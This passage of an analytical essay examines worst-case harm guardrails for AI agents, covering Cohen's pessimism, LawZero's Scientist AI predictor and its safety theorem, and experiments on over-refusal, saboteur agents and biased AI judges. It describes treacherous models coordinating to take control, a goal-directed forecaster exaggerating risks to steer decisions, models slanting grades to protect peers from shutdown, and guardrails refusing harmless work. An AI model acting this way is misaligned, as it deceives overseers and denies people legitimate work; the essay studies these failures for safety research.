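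Hubinger pointed out that some of the possible models are built to cooperate with each other. They could all copy the true model until it no longer had enough weight for the system to consult it, and then all stop copying it at once. Cohen replied that models which cooperate only because someone wrote them that way need longer descriptions, and so start with less weight. He added that with a low enough α the true model would never lose that much weight, and with too high an α it would do so quickly anyway. His point about α is correct if α is fixed, apart from the small failure probability in the guarantee. But exhausting the overseers is a way of getting them to change α, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

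Another commenter suggested that treacherous models might help each other without any agreement, because their goals partly overlap. A model might rather see another treacherous model take control than have a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that people shut the experiment down. Cohen accepted that some models would reason like this, but expected their total weight to be much lower. He argued that a model with an unrelated goal would probably value a world controlled by another treacherous model about as little as one controlled by people.

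Nobody in the exchange had experimental evidence. Cohen's public-good argument is persuasive for models that get one attempt, but a harm guardrail may give a member many. Cohen's program learns what the person would have done, which can refute a false prediction immediately. The hospital learns only that an update was installed without an outage, so theory 5 keeps its veto until the 24th installation and can cause 24 unnecessary questions on its own. If the hospital relaxes the rule after ten questions, theory 5 will still be in the set and could benefit from the change.

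Theory 5 can benefit even after it has dropped out. Suppose its hidden objective would be served by a risky action that only theory 4's forecast is blocking. When the hospital raises α to 0.12, both theories lose their vetoes and the action goes ahead. Theory 5 caused the increase and its objective is served, so it has no reason to rely on other theories to cause it.

How much this matters depends on how patient the overseers are. Cohen measured the burden by the share of decisions that need a question, and by that measure 24 questions among ten thousand decisions would be a light burden. More such members, or a smaller α that lets each one last longer, would make it heavier.

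### When is too much caution a graceful failure?

Cohen argues in *Safety cases for Pessimism* that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, this would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". His design trains an agent inside a world-model that an adversary has learned. The adversary's model must fit the data nearly as well as the best model does, but within that limit the adversary tries to give the agent low rewards. If the limit is too loose, the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, and the agent can't act.

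For some jobs, Cohen is clearly right. Suppose the hospital's agent only sorts old files. If the guardrail blocks everything the agent proposes, the files stay unsorted, and by the end of the day somebody notices and either adjusts the guardrail or sorts the files by hand. That is much better than the agent deleting the wrong files. The failure is graceful because nobody is harmed while the agent is idle and people can see that it has stopped.

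Doing nothing isn't safe if the agent's job is to prevent harm. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of getting into the unpatched server. Blocking updates for a year gives them a more than 20% chance of getting in, while sparing the hospital a 0.1% chance of an outage. Noticing that the system has stopped helps only if somebody installs the update before the attackers get in.

Asking a person can have the same problem when the answer comes too late. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, sketched a rule for when to consult the user. She assumed that asking the user can't make safe behaviour unsafe, but added that people should question this assumption. Christiano asked whether all the well-behaved systems might block at the same time. A hospital can cope with one idle agent for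 an afternoon, but if the agents running its servers and ambulance rota share a guardrail, one false alarm during an emergency could stop them all.

The failure may also go unnoticed. When the hospital bought the backup software, the agent never stopped working, and the hospital got a safe product that saves ten hours a week, so staff have no reason to think anything went wrong unless they look through the rejected products. The adversary in Cohen's design has the objective of lowering the agent's rewards in general, so too much pessimism is likely to show up as paralysis. A goal-directed member pursuing T, however, has good reason to avoid paralysis, because a system that does nothing won't install T.

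*Safety cases for Pessimism* also suggests ways to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism, some of which work better against paralysis than against selective blocking. One is to add data from actions that turned out well, which the adversary's model then has to fit. This would get a paralysed agent to act again, but theory 5 could fit all the new data and exaggerate only the risks of products that nobody has tried.

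Cohen would also limit pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie, and have the agent stay neutral about others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The hospital's guardrail already has a similar limit, since it considers only outages. Theory 5 therefore can't block a product by predicting that it will annoy the staff. But almost any new software could conceivably cause an outage, so theory 5 can still block every product it blocked before.

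A more promising suggestion is to find ways to make bad models more complex, and then reduce the pessimism. Theory 5 is so close to the edge of the credible set that one extra bit of complexity would remove it. But it is hard to add complexity to theories that give false warnings without also adding it to those that give true ones, because an accurate theory also needs extra bits to describe a rare fault that the other theories leave out.

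## What do experiments show about over-caution and slanted risk judgments?

No published experiment appears to have tested a worst-case harm rule with a goal-directed member. The closest evidence comes from experiments with simulated saboteurs, tests of honest caution, and studies of language models that judge other models' work.

### Saboteurs on a panel

The closest simulation is in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a proposal for dividing software work between people and AI agents. Five validators check each piece of work, and an honest one is right 70% of the time. If one of the five always objects, the system blocks all sound work under each of four voting policies, because a separate rule halts the work at any single objection. This result follows directly from that rule, so the simulation adds little to what the rule already implies. The proposal accepts the risk because a needless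 halt is easy to notice and recover from, whereas a missed defect may not be. A validator that objects to everything is easy to notice, but theory 5's obstruction was much less obvious because it blocked four backup products and let the fifth through.

Saboteurs seem to do less damage when they have no veto. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models ranked items in survival exercises, and the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The teams did almost as well as they did without a saboteur. They look for consensus, which dilutes any outlying opinion but also wastes the knowledge of their best member. Averaging harm forecasts likewise dilutes an exaggerated forecast, but also the best-informed one when it is an outlier.

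*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones that had to agree on a value. The dishonest agents rarely got the group to accept a bad value, but they often prevented any agreement. Honest groups often failed to agree too. The experiment covered only one dishonest strategy and two sizes of one model. In all of these studies, the researchers decided how the saboteur would behave, so none tests whether a model would exaggerate on its own.

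### The exploding bandit

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails with honest members only. They used a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms without knowing how well each one pays. Their version has ten arms, each with a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list sets the value of each feature at either 0 or 1 point. An arm's average payout is the sum of its features' values, and individual payouts vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. All the theories start with equal weight, and the agent updates the weights after every payout.

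If a single payout exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This imitates conflicts between safety and something the user wants, such as profit. The level is the average payout expected from the best of the ten arms, about 4.1 points. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent favours arms with high predicted payouts, but the guardrail removes every arm whose harm forecast is above the threshold. If it removes all ten, the episode ends.

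Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

- the worst-case rule of Proposition 4.5, with various values of α
- the Proposition 3.3 rule, which uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm
- the weighted average of all the forecasts
- a guardrail that cheats by using the true list's forecast

The first pull already shows why the worst-case rule can block so much. All the lists have equal weight at that point, so if α is below 1/1,024, every list is in the credible set. For any arm, the set then includes a list on which all of that arm's features are worth a point, and the guardrail uses that list's forecast. The chance of an explosion comes out like this:

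| Features the arm has | Weighted average | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 7% | 45% |
| 5 | 14% | 81% |

With a threshold of 10%, the worst-case rule allows only arms with two or fewer features. By the same arithmetic, about 57% of episodes have no such arm, so they end before the agent pulls any arm. The weighted average allows arms with up to four features, and fewer than 1% of episodes would end immediately.

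The experiment's results fit this calculation. With α near 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Raising the threshold didn't help much, because the forecasts were usually well above the true risk. With α near 1, the credible set shrinks towards the single most probable list, so the guardrail rejected very little and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, explosions came early enough to start reducing it.

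At intermediate values of α, the worst-case rule did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The Proposition 3.3 rule was about as cautious as the worst-case rule with a low α, although the experiment violates the Proposition 3.3 rule's assumption that observations are independent.

The cheating guardrail, which knows the true risk of each action, had almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. So even this guardrail needs a threshold that suits the number of actions.

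The settings that left the agent useful had no meaningful guarantee. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. In a separate run without any guardrail, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the highest forecast was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly because the forecasts were too high for the safer arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, the highest forecast at a large α was usually too low.

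No member of this committee was dishonest, so the lost reward came from honest caution. In their first listed open problem, Bengio and colleagues ask whether the amount this caution hampers the agent can be bounded, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. A bound would also limit a goal-directed member if it held for any theories in the credible set, whatever the reason for their high forecasts, but not if it assumed that errors were honest.

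The missing experiment could be run with a small change to the exploding bandit. Someone could add a theory that copies the true list's predictions for nine arms and exaggerates the danger of the tenth. While the guardrail rejects the tenth arm, the copy's weight relative to the true list stays the same, and the drop in reward would measure the effect of the copy's veto. The experiment would need an intermediate α, because at the α that the guarantee requires, theories that don't exaggerate danger would already block so many arms that one more veto might make no visible difference.

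### False alarms in working guardrails

The guardrails that companies use today are mostly classifiers that flag prompts or responses as harmful. They show how often a safety check flags something harmless even when nobody is exaggerating the risk, although, unlike a worst-case rule, they don't take the highest forecast from a credible set.

Guardrails vary widely in how often they reject harmless prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three on 1,805 harmless prompts. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, rejected 33 (1.8%), GradSafe rejected three, and JBShield rejected one. The study attributes the lower figures to more permissive detection rules, and Llama Guard also stopped more attacks. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), three guardrails wrongly flagged 1, 14 and 85 of the same 238 harmless items, or from 0.4% to 36%.

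How often models refuse harmless prompts depends heavily on how closely those prompts resemble harmful ones. A thousand of the prompts in *HE-Guardrail* came from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse prompts they should answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected prompts closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. On these prompts, refusal rates rose sharply for Meta's older Llama 2 models and changed less for DeepSeek-R1.

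*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found a similar effect in a guardrail that handles both images and text. The guardrail's block rate for harmful prompts was at least 85 percentage points higher than for ordinary harmless ones, but only about 20 points higher than for deliberately difficult harmless ones. Since it blocked 99 of 100 harmful prompts, it must have blocked roughly three in four of the difficult harmless ones. A harm guardrail for an AI agent would have to classify many such cases, because urgent repairs to important systems are usually close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

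Outsiders can also provoke needless refusals by AI agents that use tools, as *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found.

These errors add up when every member has a veto. If each of six honest members independently raises a false alarm for 2% of safe actions, the worst-case rule blocks 11% of safe actions. With a hundred members, it blocks 87%. Real members share many of their errors, so the actual figures would be lower. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested every committee that could be formed from six language models, requiring unanimous approval for each of 492 database queries. Two or three strong judges filtered out many bad queries and still passed most good ones, but each extra judge added another chance of a veto.

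### How honest false alarms hide deliberate ones

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 1,000 safe updates in a year, and honest members wrongly block 2% of them. The hospital would expect 20 false alarms, give or take about four from year to year. If theory 5 adds four more, the total of 24 is within the normal variation. If honest members wrongly blocked only 0.1%, the hospital would expect one false alarm. Theory 5's four would then bring the total to five, which would happen by chance less than once in 250 years.

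A high rate of honest false alarms also makes investigation less productive. An investigator who picks one of the 24 false alarms at random has a one-in-six chance of finding a deliberate one, compared with four in five if there are only five false alarms. And the hospital usually can't tell which blocks were false alarms.

The hospital also cannot assume that the honest rate stays at 2%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured false-alarm rates for Llama Guard 3 ranging from 2.4% on one dataset to 35.3% on another. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that the false-alarm rates of small classifiers that read a language model's internal state drifted when developers updated the model but left the classifiers unchanged. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts fixed this in all nine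 cases in the first phase of the study. A sudden rise in blocked actions could therefore mean that a member has started to exaggerate, that the work has become harder to judge, or that somebody has updated a model.

A lone objection is also weak evidence. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 designs for language-model judges. They were 96.5% accurate on average, but two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items.

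Honest errors are also most common when a single vote can change the outcome. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had a panel of seven models vote on whether code was correct. The panel rejected correct code 7.5% of the time when the vote was lopsided and 33.7% of the time when it was close. The study attributes this partly to the large share of strict, less accurate judges on the panel, but with only seven judges it doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. If a goal-directed member exaggerated only about borderline actions, its exaggerations would be harder to detect because honest mistakes are most common there.

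### Language models that slant their verdicts

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether a language model's verdict as a judge depends on what it is told the verdict will cause. They had three models label the same 1,520 AI responses, which ranged from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added a note to the judge's instructions saying that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

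The judges became more lenient. Averaged over two safety benchmarks, the share of unsafe verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note. The largest drop was on subtly harmful responses, where one judge's share of unsafe verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of 4,560 records of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

The results are less uniform than those averages suggest. Unsafe verdicts fell in fewer than two-thirds of the 72 comparisons on the two benchmarks, rose in 16 and stayed the same in the rest. Gupta and colleagues count the unchanged comparisons as lenient. They predicted that the promise of wide release would make judges stricter, but it made them more lenient on average. They suggest that training has given the models a general habit of avoiding conflict, which is different from working out what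 a verdict will lead to. The neutral instructions contained no note, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of adding any official-sounding text.

On a third benchmark, however, which was made up of ordinary questions, all three judges called refusals unsafe more often when they had a note about consequences. The increase was up to 11 points for the largest judge. This is a hint that such notes can also produce extra false alarms, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

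Models also judge their own actions more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions in coding and computer-use tasks. The models rated the same action better when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it afresh. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals towards more caution were five to ten times rarer.

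Simply telling the model that it had written the action had little effect, and more reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably doesn't have the same causes as deliberate collusion between scheming models, though it can have similar consequences.

*Peer preservation*, in which a model protects another AI system from shutdown, is the clearest case of a report slanted to bring about an outcome. Potter and colleagues first reported it in 2026, and *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* repeated some of their tests on five models. In one scenario, a model marks 20 answers by another AI agent, which will be withdrawn if its score is too low. The answers are bad enough that honest marking would get the agent withdrawn. In another, the model must grade a year of losses, and the honest grade, a C, triggers the shutdown.

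The models biased their evaluations in the other agent's favour, and did so more when the two had a record of working well together. The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Another language model did much of the scoring, and the replication didn't establish why the effect occurs. However, four models in the replication protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown, so loyalty to other AIs is not a good explanation.

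Nearly all these slants make something look safer or better than it is, which a worst-case rule already guards against. The hidden goals that Bengio and colleagues use as examples in the 2026 paper, such as escaping human oversight, also depend on harm being understated.

But the direction of the slant depends on the question. A model biased toward keeping another agent running would have to understate the agent's faults when asked to rate its performance. If a guardrail instead required the model to estimate how likely the shutdown is to cause harm, the same bias could lead it to overstate the risk, and a single member could then block the shutdown. The peer-preservation experiments make this plausible, but they don't include a question about harm from the shutdown.

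Many of the models used as judges in these studies are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias on judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that newer judges still respond to irrelevant changes, such as a different emotional tone. These changes altered 9.7 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The biases have no evident goal, so they are stronger evidence that judges will make errors than that they will act strategically.

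*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) comes closer to testing strategy, using a classic model from economics. An adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act on one that is higher by a fixed gap. Theory predicts that the adviser will be vague and reveal only a range. Eight language models sent 39,569 messages in this role, and by default they reported the true number plus the gap. A listener who knows the gap can subtract it to recover the true number. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models could work out the ranges exactly, and the strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. The researchers conclude that the models can be strategic but aren't inclined to be, and add that vagueness wouldn't have helped them in this set-up anyway.

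A worst-case rule doesn't subtract known exaggeration from forecasts, so a member that openly added one percentage point to its honest forecast of 0.1% would still block the hospital's update.

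## Does training a predictor without goals rule out false alarms?

Theory 5 exaggerates because it has a goal, so one remedy is to build forecasters without goals. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI for this purpose. The central part of Scientist AI is the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement, such as "this update will cause an outage", and returns the probability that it is true. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the right kind of training would make such a network very unlikely to acquire goals of its own. But their argument mostly concerns predictors that understate harm, and it is much weaker for those that overstate it.

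### How the training keeps goals out

LawZero would convert all text before training so that the Predictor doesn't pick up the aims of the people who wrote it, a step it calls *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs go into the dataset as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence how likely the statement is to be true.

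This would help with the network that learned from the hospital's IT staff and picked up their aim of avoiding complaints. In contextualised data, an engineer's warning about an update is an event to be explained. The server may be fragile, or the engineer may dislike complaints, and the Predictor has to weigh both explanations.

The second ingredient is *consequence-invariant training*. The training procedure must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its forecasts bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning from the effects of its answers and, less obviously, keeping whichever version turned out most accurate after release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays for Brazil and loses on purpose. The Predictor can't raise its score this way because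 it trains on a fixed dataset. It can still forecast the consequences of its own answers when asked, and engineers can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Swapping two futures that have the same prior probability should not change how training treats the Predictor. It would change if training rewarded the Predictor for bringing about one of them.

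In Bengio and colleagues' example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecast influences the direction. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. However, it can steer the number towards 0, because reflecting the number line leaves 0 in place. If the number starts at 0, this amounts to a preference for the status quo, the simplest of the motives for blocking the hospital's updates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception but don't analyse how much protection the symmetry gives in realistic cases.

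A predictor that gives every statement the same probability is also consequence-invariant, so consequence invariance doesn't make forecasts accurate. Accuracy must come from the third ingredient, the training target. The *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce, is zero only if the Predictor gives every statement its Bayesian posterior probability. That probability is the weighted average of the theories' forecasts, not the highest forecast, so a theory with little weight has no veto.

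In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect goals to be rare. The network starts with random settings, which are unlikely to produce the many coordinated choices that pursuing a goal requires. The predictor that training aims to produce has no goal either, so the difficulty is making sure the network doesn't acquire one during training.

### The guardrail and Theorem 5.26

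Before the system releases an answer, the software around the Predictor asks it for two probabilities of a harm that the designers have specified. One is the probability if the system releases the answer, and the other is the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ τ

where τ is a limit that the designers choose. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For small probabilities, a tenfold increase adds about 2.3. With τ at 2.3, the guardrail would therefore block an answer that raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.11%, but not one that raised it from 10% to 40%. Where the background risk is low, a tiny exaggeration in absolute terms is enough to block.

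In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also forecasts a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

The guardrail compares two forecasts, so it blocks nothing if the predictor forecasts equally high risk for releasing an action and withholding it. But a predictor can cause a false alarm without overstating the action's risk, by understating the risk of withholding it. Suppose the hospital faces a 1% chance of harm whether it installs an update or waits. If the Predictor correctly gives 1% for installing but only 0.1% for waiting, the difference is just over 2.3, and the guardrail blocks the update.

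The safety theorem concerns *dangerous* predictors. Bengio and colleagues score a predictor by how much deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with a policy of always withholding. They calculate this score using the honest posterior, not the predictor's own forecasts. A predictor is dangerous if its score exceeds a limit, A_safe.

Training depends on chance, through the random starting settings and the order of the data, so it could produce many different predictors. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that it has produced a dangerous one after any number of steps, t:

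ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here ν_t is the probability distribution over predictors after t steps. Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when all settings are random. *C_bad* is the most that training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

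After t steps, the fraction of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad times its starting value, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The argument therefore depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

Bengio and colleagues offer a geometric argument about R_shell. Its simplest form assumes that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that the predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large share of the squared error falls in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. With 10,000 dimensions, ten of which matter, the average share is 0.1%, and the bound they use puts the chance of a share above 1% at less than 10^−30. But such large shares may not be rare if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss.

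Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training gets no signal about which predictors are dangerous. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if the features that make a network accurate also make it goal-directed. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't prove it.

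### A predictor that blocks everything counts as safe

Deploying a predictor that always makes the guardrail withhold is the same as always withholding, so such a predictor has a score of zero and can't be dangerous, regardless of why it does so.

Adding the harms of delay to the specification doesn't change this. Suppose the hospital counts a break-in as harm, and the chance of one is 20% in a year without updates. A predictor that blocks every update leaves the risk at 20%, the same as under the comparison policy, so its score is zero. An honest predictor lets the updates through and reduces the risk to, say, 1%. Its score would be negative, but the definition replaces negative scores with zero, so both predictors score zero and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

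The guardrail does better than the score in this case. If an honest Predictor forecasts less harm from installing the update than from waiting, the difference in log-odds is negative and the guardrail allows the update. But the theorem doesn't limit the chance of getting a predictor that falsely forecasts more harm from installing than from waiting.

In Remark 5.10, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume withholding is the conservative option, and they say that settings where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. They also say the system needs a conservative default action or policy when the guardrail judges actions instead of answers. The assumption about withholding is reasonable for questions about toxins, since a user who gets no answer loses little. It fits less well with Lu and Bengio's example, in which an agent proposes a software patch and the Predictor estimates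 the chances that it will repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Lu and Bengio would have the system forecast benefits as well as harms, and they list responses to a doubtful action other than withholding it.

The theorem does cover some false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 40 maintenance jobs to approve. Twenty of them each raise the log-odds of an outage by 0.1, the other 20 each lower it by 0.1, and the effects add up. With τ at 0.2, an honest predictor allows all 40, and the risk doesn't change. A predictor that exaggerates the danger of the 20 jobs that lower the risk blocks those and allows the rest. The log-odds of an outage then rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by about seven. If A_safe is 1, this predictor is dangerous by the definition, even though it never understated a risk. But its false alarms count only because they led to the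 specified harm, so it would have been safe if it had blocked all 40 jobs.

Bengio and colleagues also show a preference for withholding when they consider what would happen if the posterior came to favour an explanation of the data that involves a hidden malicious agent. They find this tolerable partly because the posterior would then give that agent's harms a high probability, which would push the guardrail towards withholding. This is a sensible way to avoid missed harms, but it would produce repeated false alarms if the explanation were wrong.

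### One overestimate against ten thousand underestimates

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors are. To do severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to pass about 100 risky replies per user. That takes 10,000 underestimates. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes them all is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They add that the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

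They don't make the same calculation for overestimates, but it is easy to do with their figures. Blocking one safe action takes one overestimate. If overestimates are as common as underestimates, 1% of predictors will block any given safe action. Over 300 safe actions, the average predictor raises three false alarms, and about 95% of predictors raise at least one. The same assumptions give the following fractions for this and earlier examples:

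| Result | Errors needed | Fraction of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| One safe update blocked | 1 overestimate | 10^−2 |
| Backup product T installed because P, Q, R and S are blocked | 4 overestimates | about 10^−8 |
| The 20 helpful maintenance jobs blocked | 20 overestimates | about 10^−40 |
| Severe harm to 100 chatbot users | 10,000 underestimates | 10^−20,000 |

The proof of Theorem 5.26 would also work for a different set of predictors, such as all those that block a particular safe update, with new values for the bound's two factors. But the new R_shell would be at least about 1% on these figures, so the bound would be almost uninformative. The rarity argument protects against false alarms only to the extent that they have to be numerous and coordinated.

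A defender of the argument could reply that a predictor can wrongly block one update in a hundred without having a goal. To serve a hidden objective over months, it would have to exaggerate about the right actions and stay accurate about the rest, which again takes many coordinated errors. The table supports this reply. Installing T requires four particular false alarms, and only about one predictor in a hundred million would produce them by chance. A campaign of 20 false alarms is practically impossible without training that favours it, and consequence-invariant training is designed not to.

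The reply is convincing for long campaigns that need many separate errors, but some campaigns need fewer than they seem to. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it gives the same answer to the same question. If it overestimates the danger of an update once, it will do so every time the agent proposes that update in the same circumstances, and a hundred refusals may come from a single error. Related errors also tend to occur together. If a predictor assigns far too high a probability to the server having a failing disk, it will probably exaggerate the risk of every update to that server. Underestimates also cluster in these ways, so 10^−20,000 is far too small an estimate for real networks, but the chatbot case still needs errors across many different conversations.

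Sometimes a single block is enough to cause harm, as with the access log that the server was about to overwrite. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from one mistaken prediction, so it does not cover such cases. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement that accompanied the paper, also excludes one-off honest mistakes.

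A single block is also poor evidence of a goal. Bengio and colleagues describe the statistical signature of intention as reliably producing an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. One in a hundred predictors without goals would have blocked the copying of the log by accident, so the block lacks this signature, and its improbability doesn't show that the predictor was steering. The same chance is too high for the rarity argument to rule out such a block beforehand.

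The 1% for overestimates is a guess and could be too low early in training. Bengio and colleagues note that engineers can start the predictor with forecasts close to 50%, so that it is unlikely to put the chance of a harm near zero by accident. A predictor in that state would block everything under a fixed limit like the hospital's 1%, but almost nothing under the log-odds rule, because both forecasts would be near 50% and their difference would be near zero.

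If a worst-case rule used several Predictors as its members, each could again veto an action on its own, and their false alarms would add up. Theorem 5.26 applies to a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether its guarantee holds when several interact.

### What the training target does for exaggeration

The theorem doesn't cover most false alarms, but training does penalize them, because the loss is above zero whenever a forecast is higher or lower than the posterior. If a predictor forecasts a 1.1% chance of an outage when the posterior gives 0.15%, training pushes the forecast towards 0.15%. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give some weight to the harm questions used by the guardrail, so a predictor can't do well by being accurate only on other questions.

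This improves on scoring rules, which need an outcome, because the posterior probability of an outage exists whether or not anyone installs the update. If training could compute that probability exactly, it would penalize exaggeration about blocked actions as much as exaggeration about any others.

In practice, nobody can compute the posterior for a problem of this size, so the Predictor only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough computation, large errors in either direction become rare among the questions people actually ask. Their separate guarantee of *epistemic caution* is less useful here because it covers only forecasts that are very close to 0 or 1 when the posterior isn't. At a typical setting, forecasting a 20% risk for an update whose posterior risk is 0.15% wouldn't count as a failure. LawZero has yet to show how close a trained Predictor comes to its target.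 According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Penalising underestimates of harm more heavily than overestimates during training would teach the Predictor to exaggerate. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that this would undermine the design, because a classifier that artificially gives double weight to one class has a preference. Designers who fear missed harms more than false alarms can instead set a stricter limit in the guardrail, which people can see and change without altering the forecasts.

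Even a perfectly trained Predictor can overestimate harm, because the posterior probability it learns to report can be too high. With the five theories from the hospital example, the true risk of an outage is 0.1%, but the posterior probability is 0.15% because theory 5 forecasts 1.1% and still has a weight of 5%. The Predictor would report 0.15% for as long as the update stayed blocked and no other evidence came in.

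## Can asking a trusted mentor limit how often false alarms work?

When the fallback is to do nothing, theory 5 can block the same update for ten years without losing any weight. If the system asks a mentor instead, theory 5 can lose weight by predicting the mentor's answer wrongly. Suppose the mentor is the hospital's engineer, and each theory also predicts what the engineer will choose. Theories 1 to 4 each give a 99% chance that the engineer will install the update, and theory 5 gives 2%. When the engineer installs it, theory 5's weight drops from 5% to about 0.1%, below the 4% it needs for a veto.

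A member therefore loses some credibility when it raises a false alarm, and it can lose its veto if the alarm is blatantly false. How well this protects the hospital depends on how many questions the engineer has to answer before the dishonest members run out of credibility. In theory, that number ranges from about a hundred to more than anyone could ever ask, depending on the assumptions.

### An agent that hands over to its mentor

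Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent values each plan by the lowest reward that any of its leading world-models predicts. It also keeps a set of models of its mentor. At each step, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model in proportion to their posterior weights and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

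Suppose theory 5 predicts that the agent will never receive another reward after the update. The agent won't install the update on its own. But 95% of the draws select one of theories 1 to 4, under which an engineer who installs the update does well, so the agent may hand over to the engineer. If the engineer then installs the update and the rewards continue, theory 5's weight falls to zero, because it had ruled out any further rewards.

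Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of handing over to the mentor shrinks towards zero. So false alarms can't keep the agent below the mentor's level for ever, but Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on how long that can last. They also point out that nobody can bound an agent's total losses in fully general environments, because some contain traps the agent can't escape.

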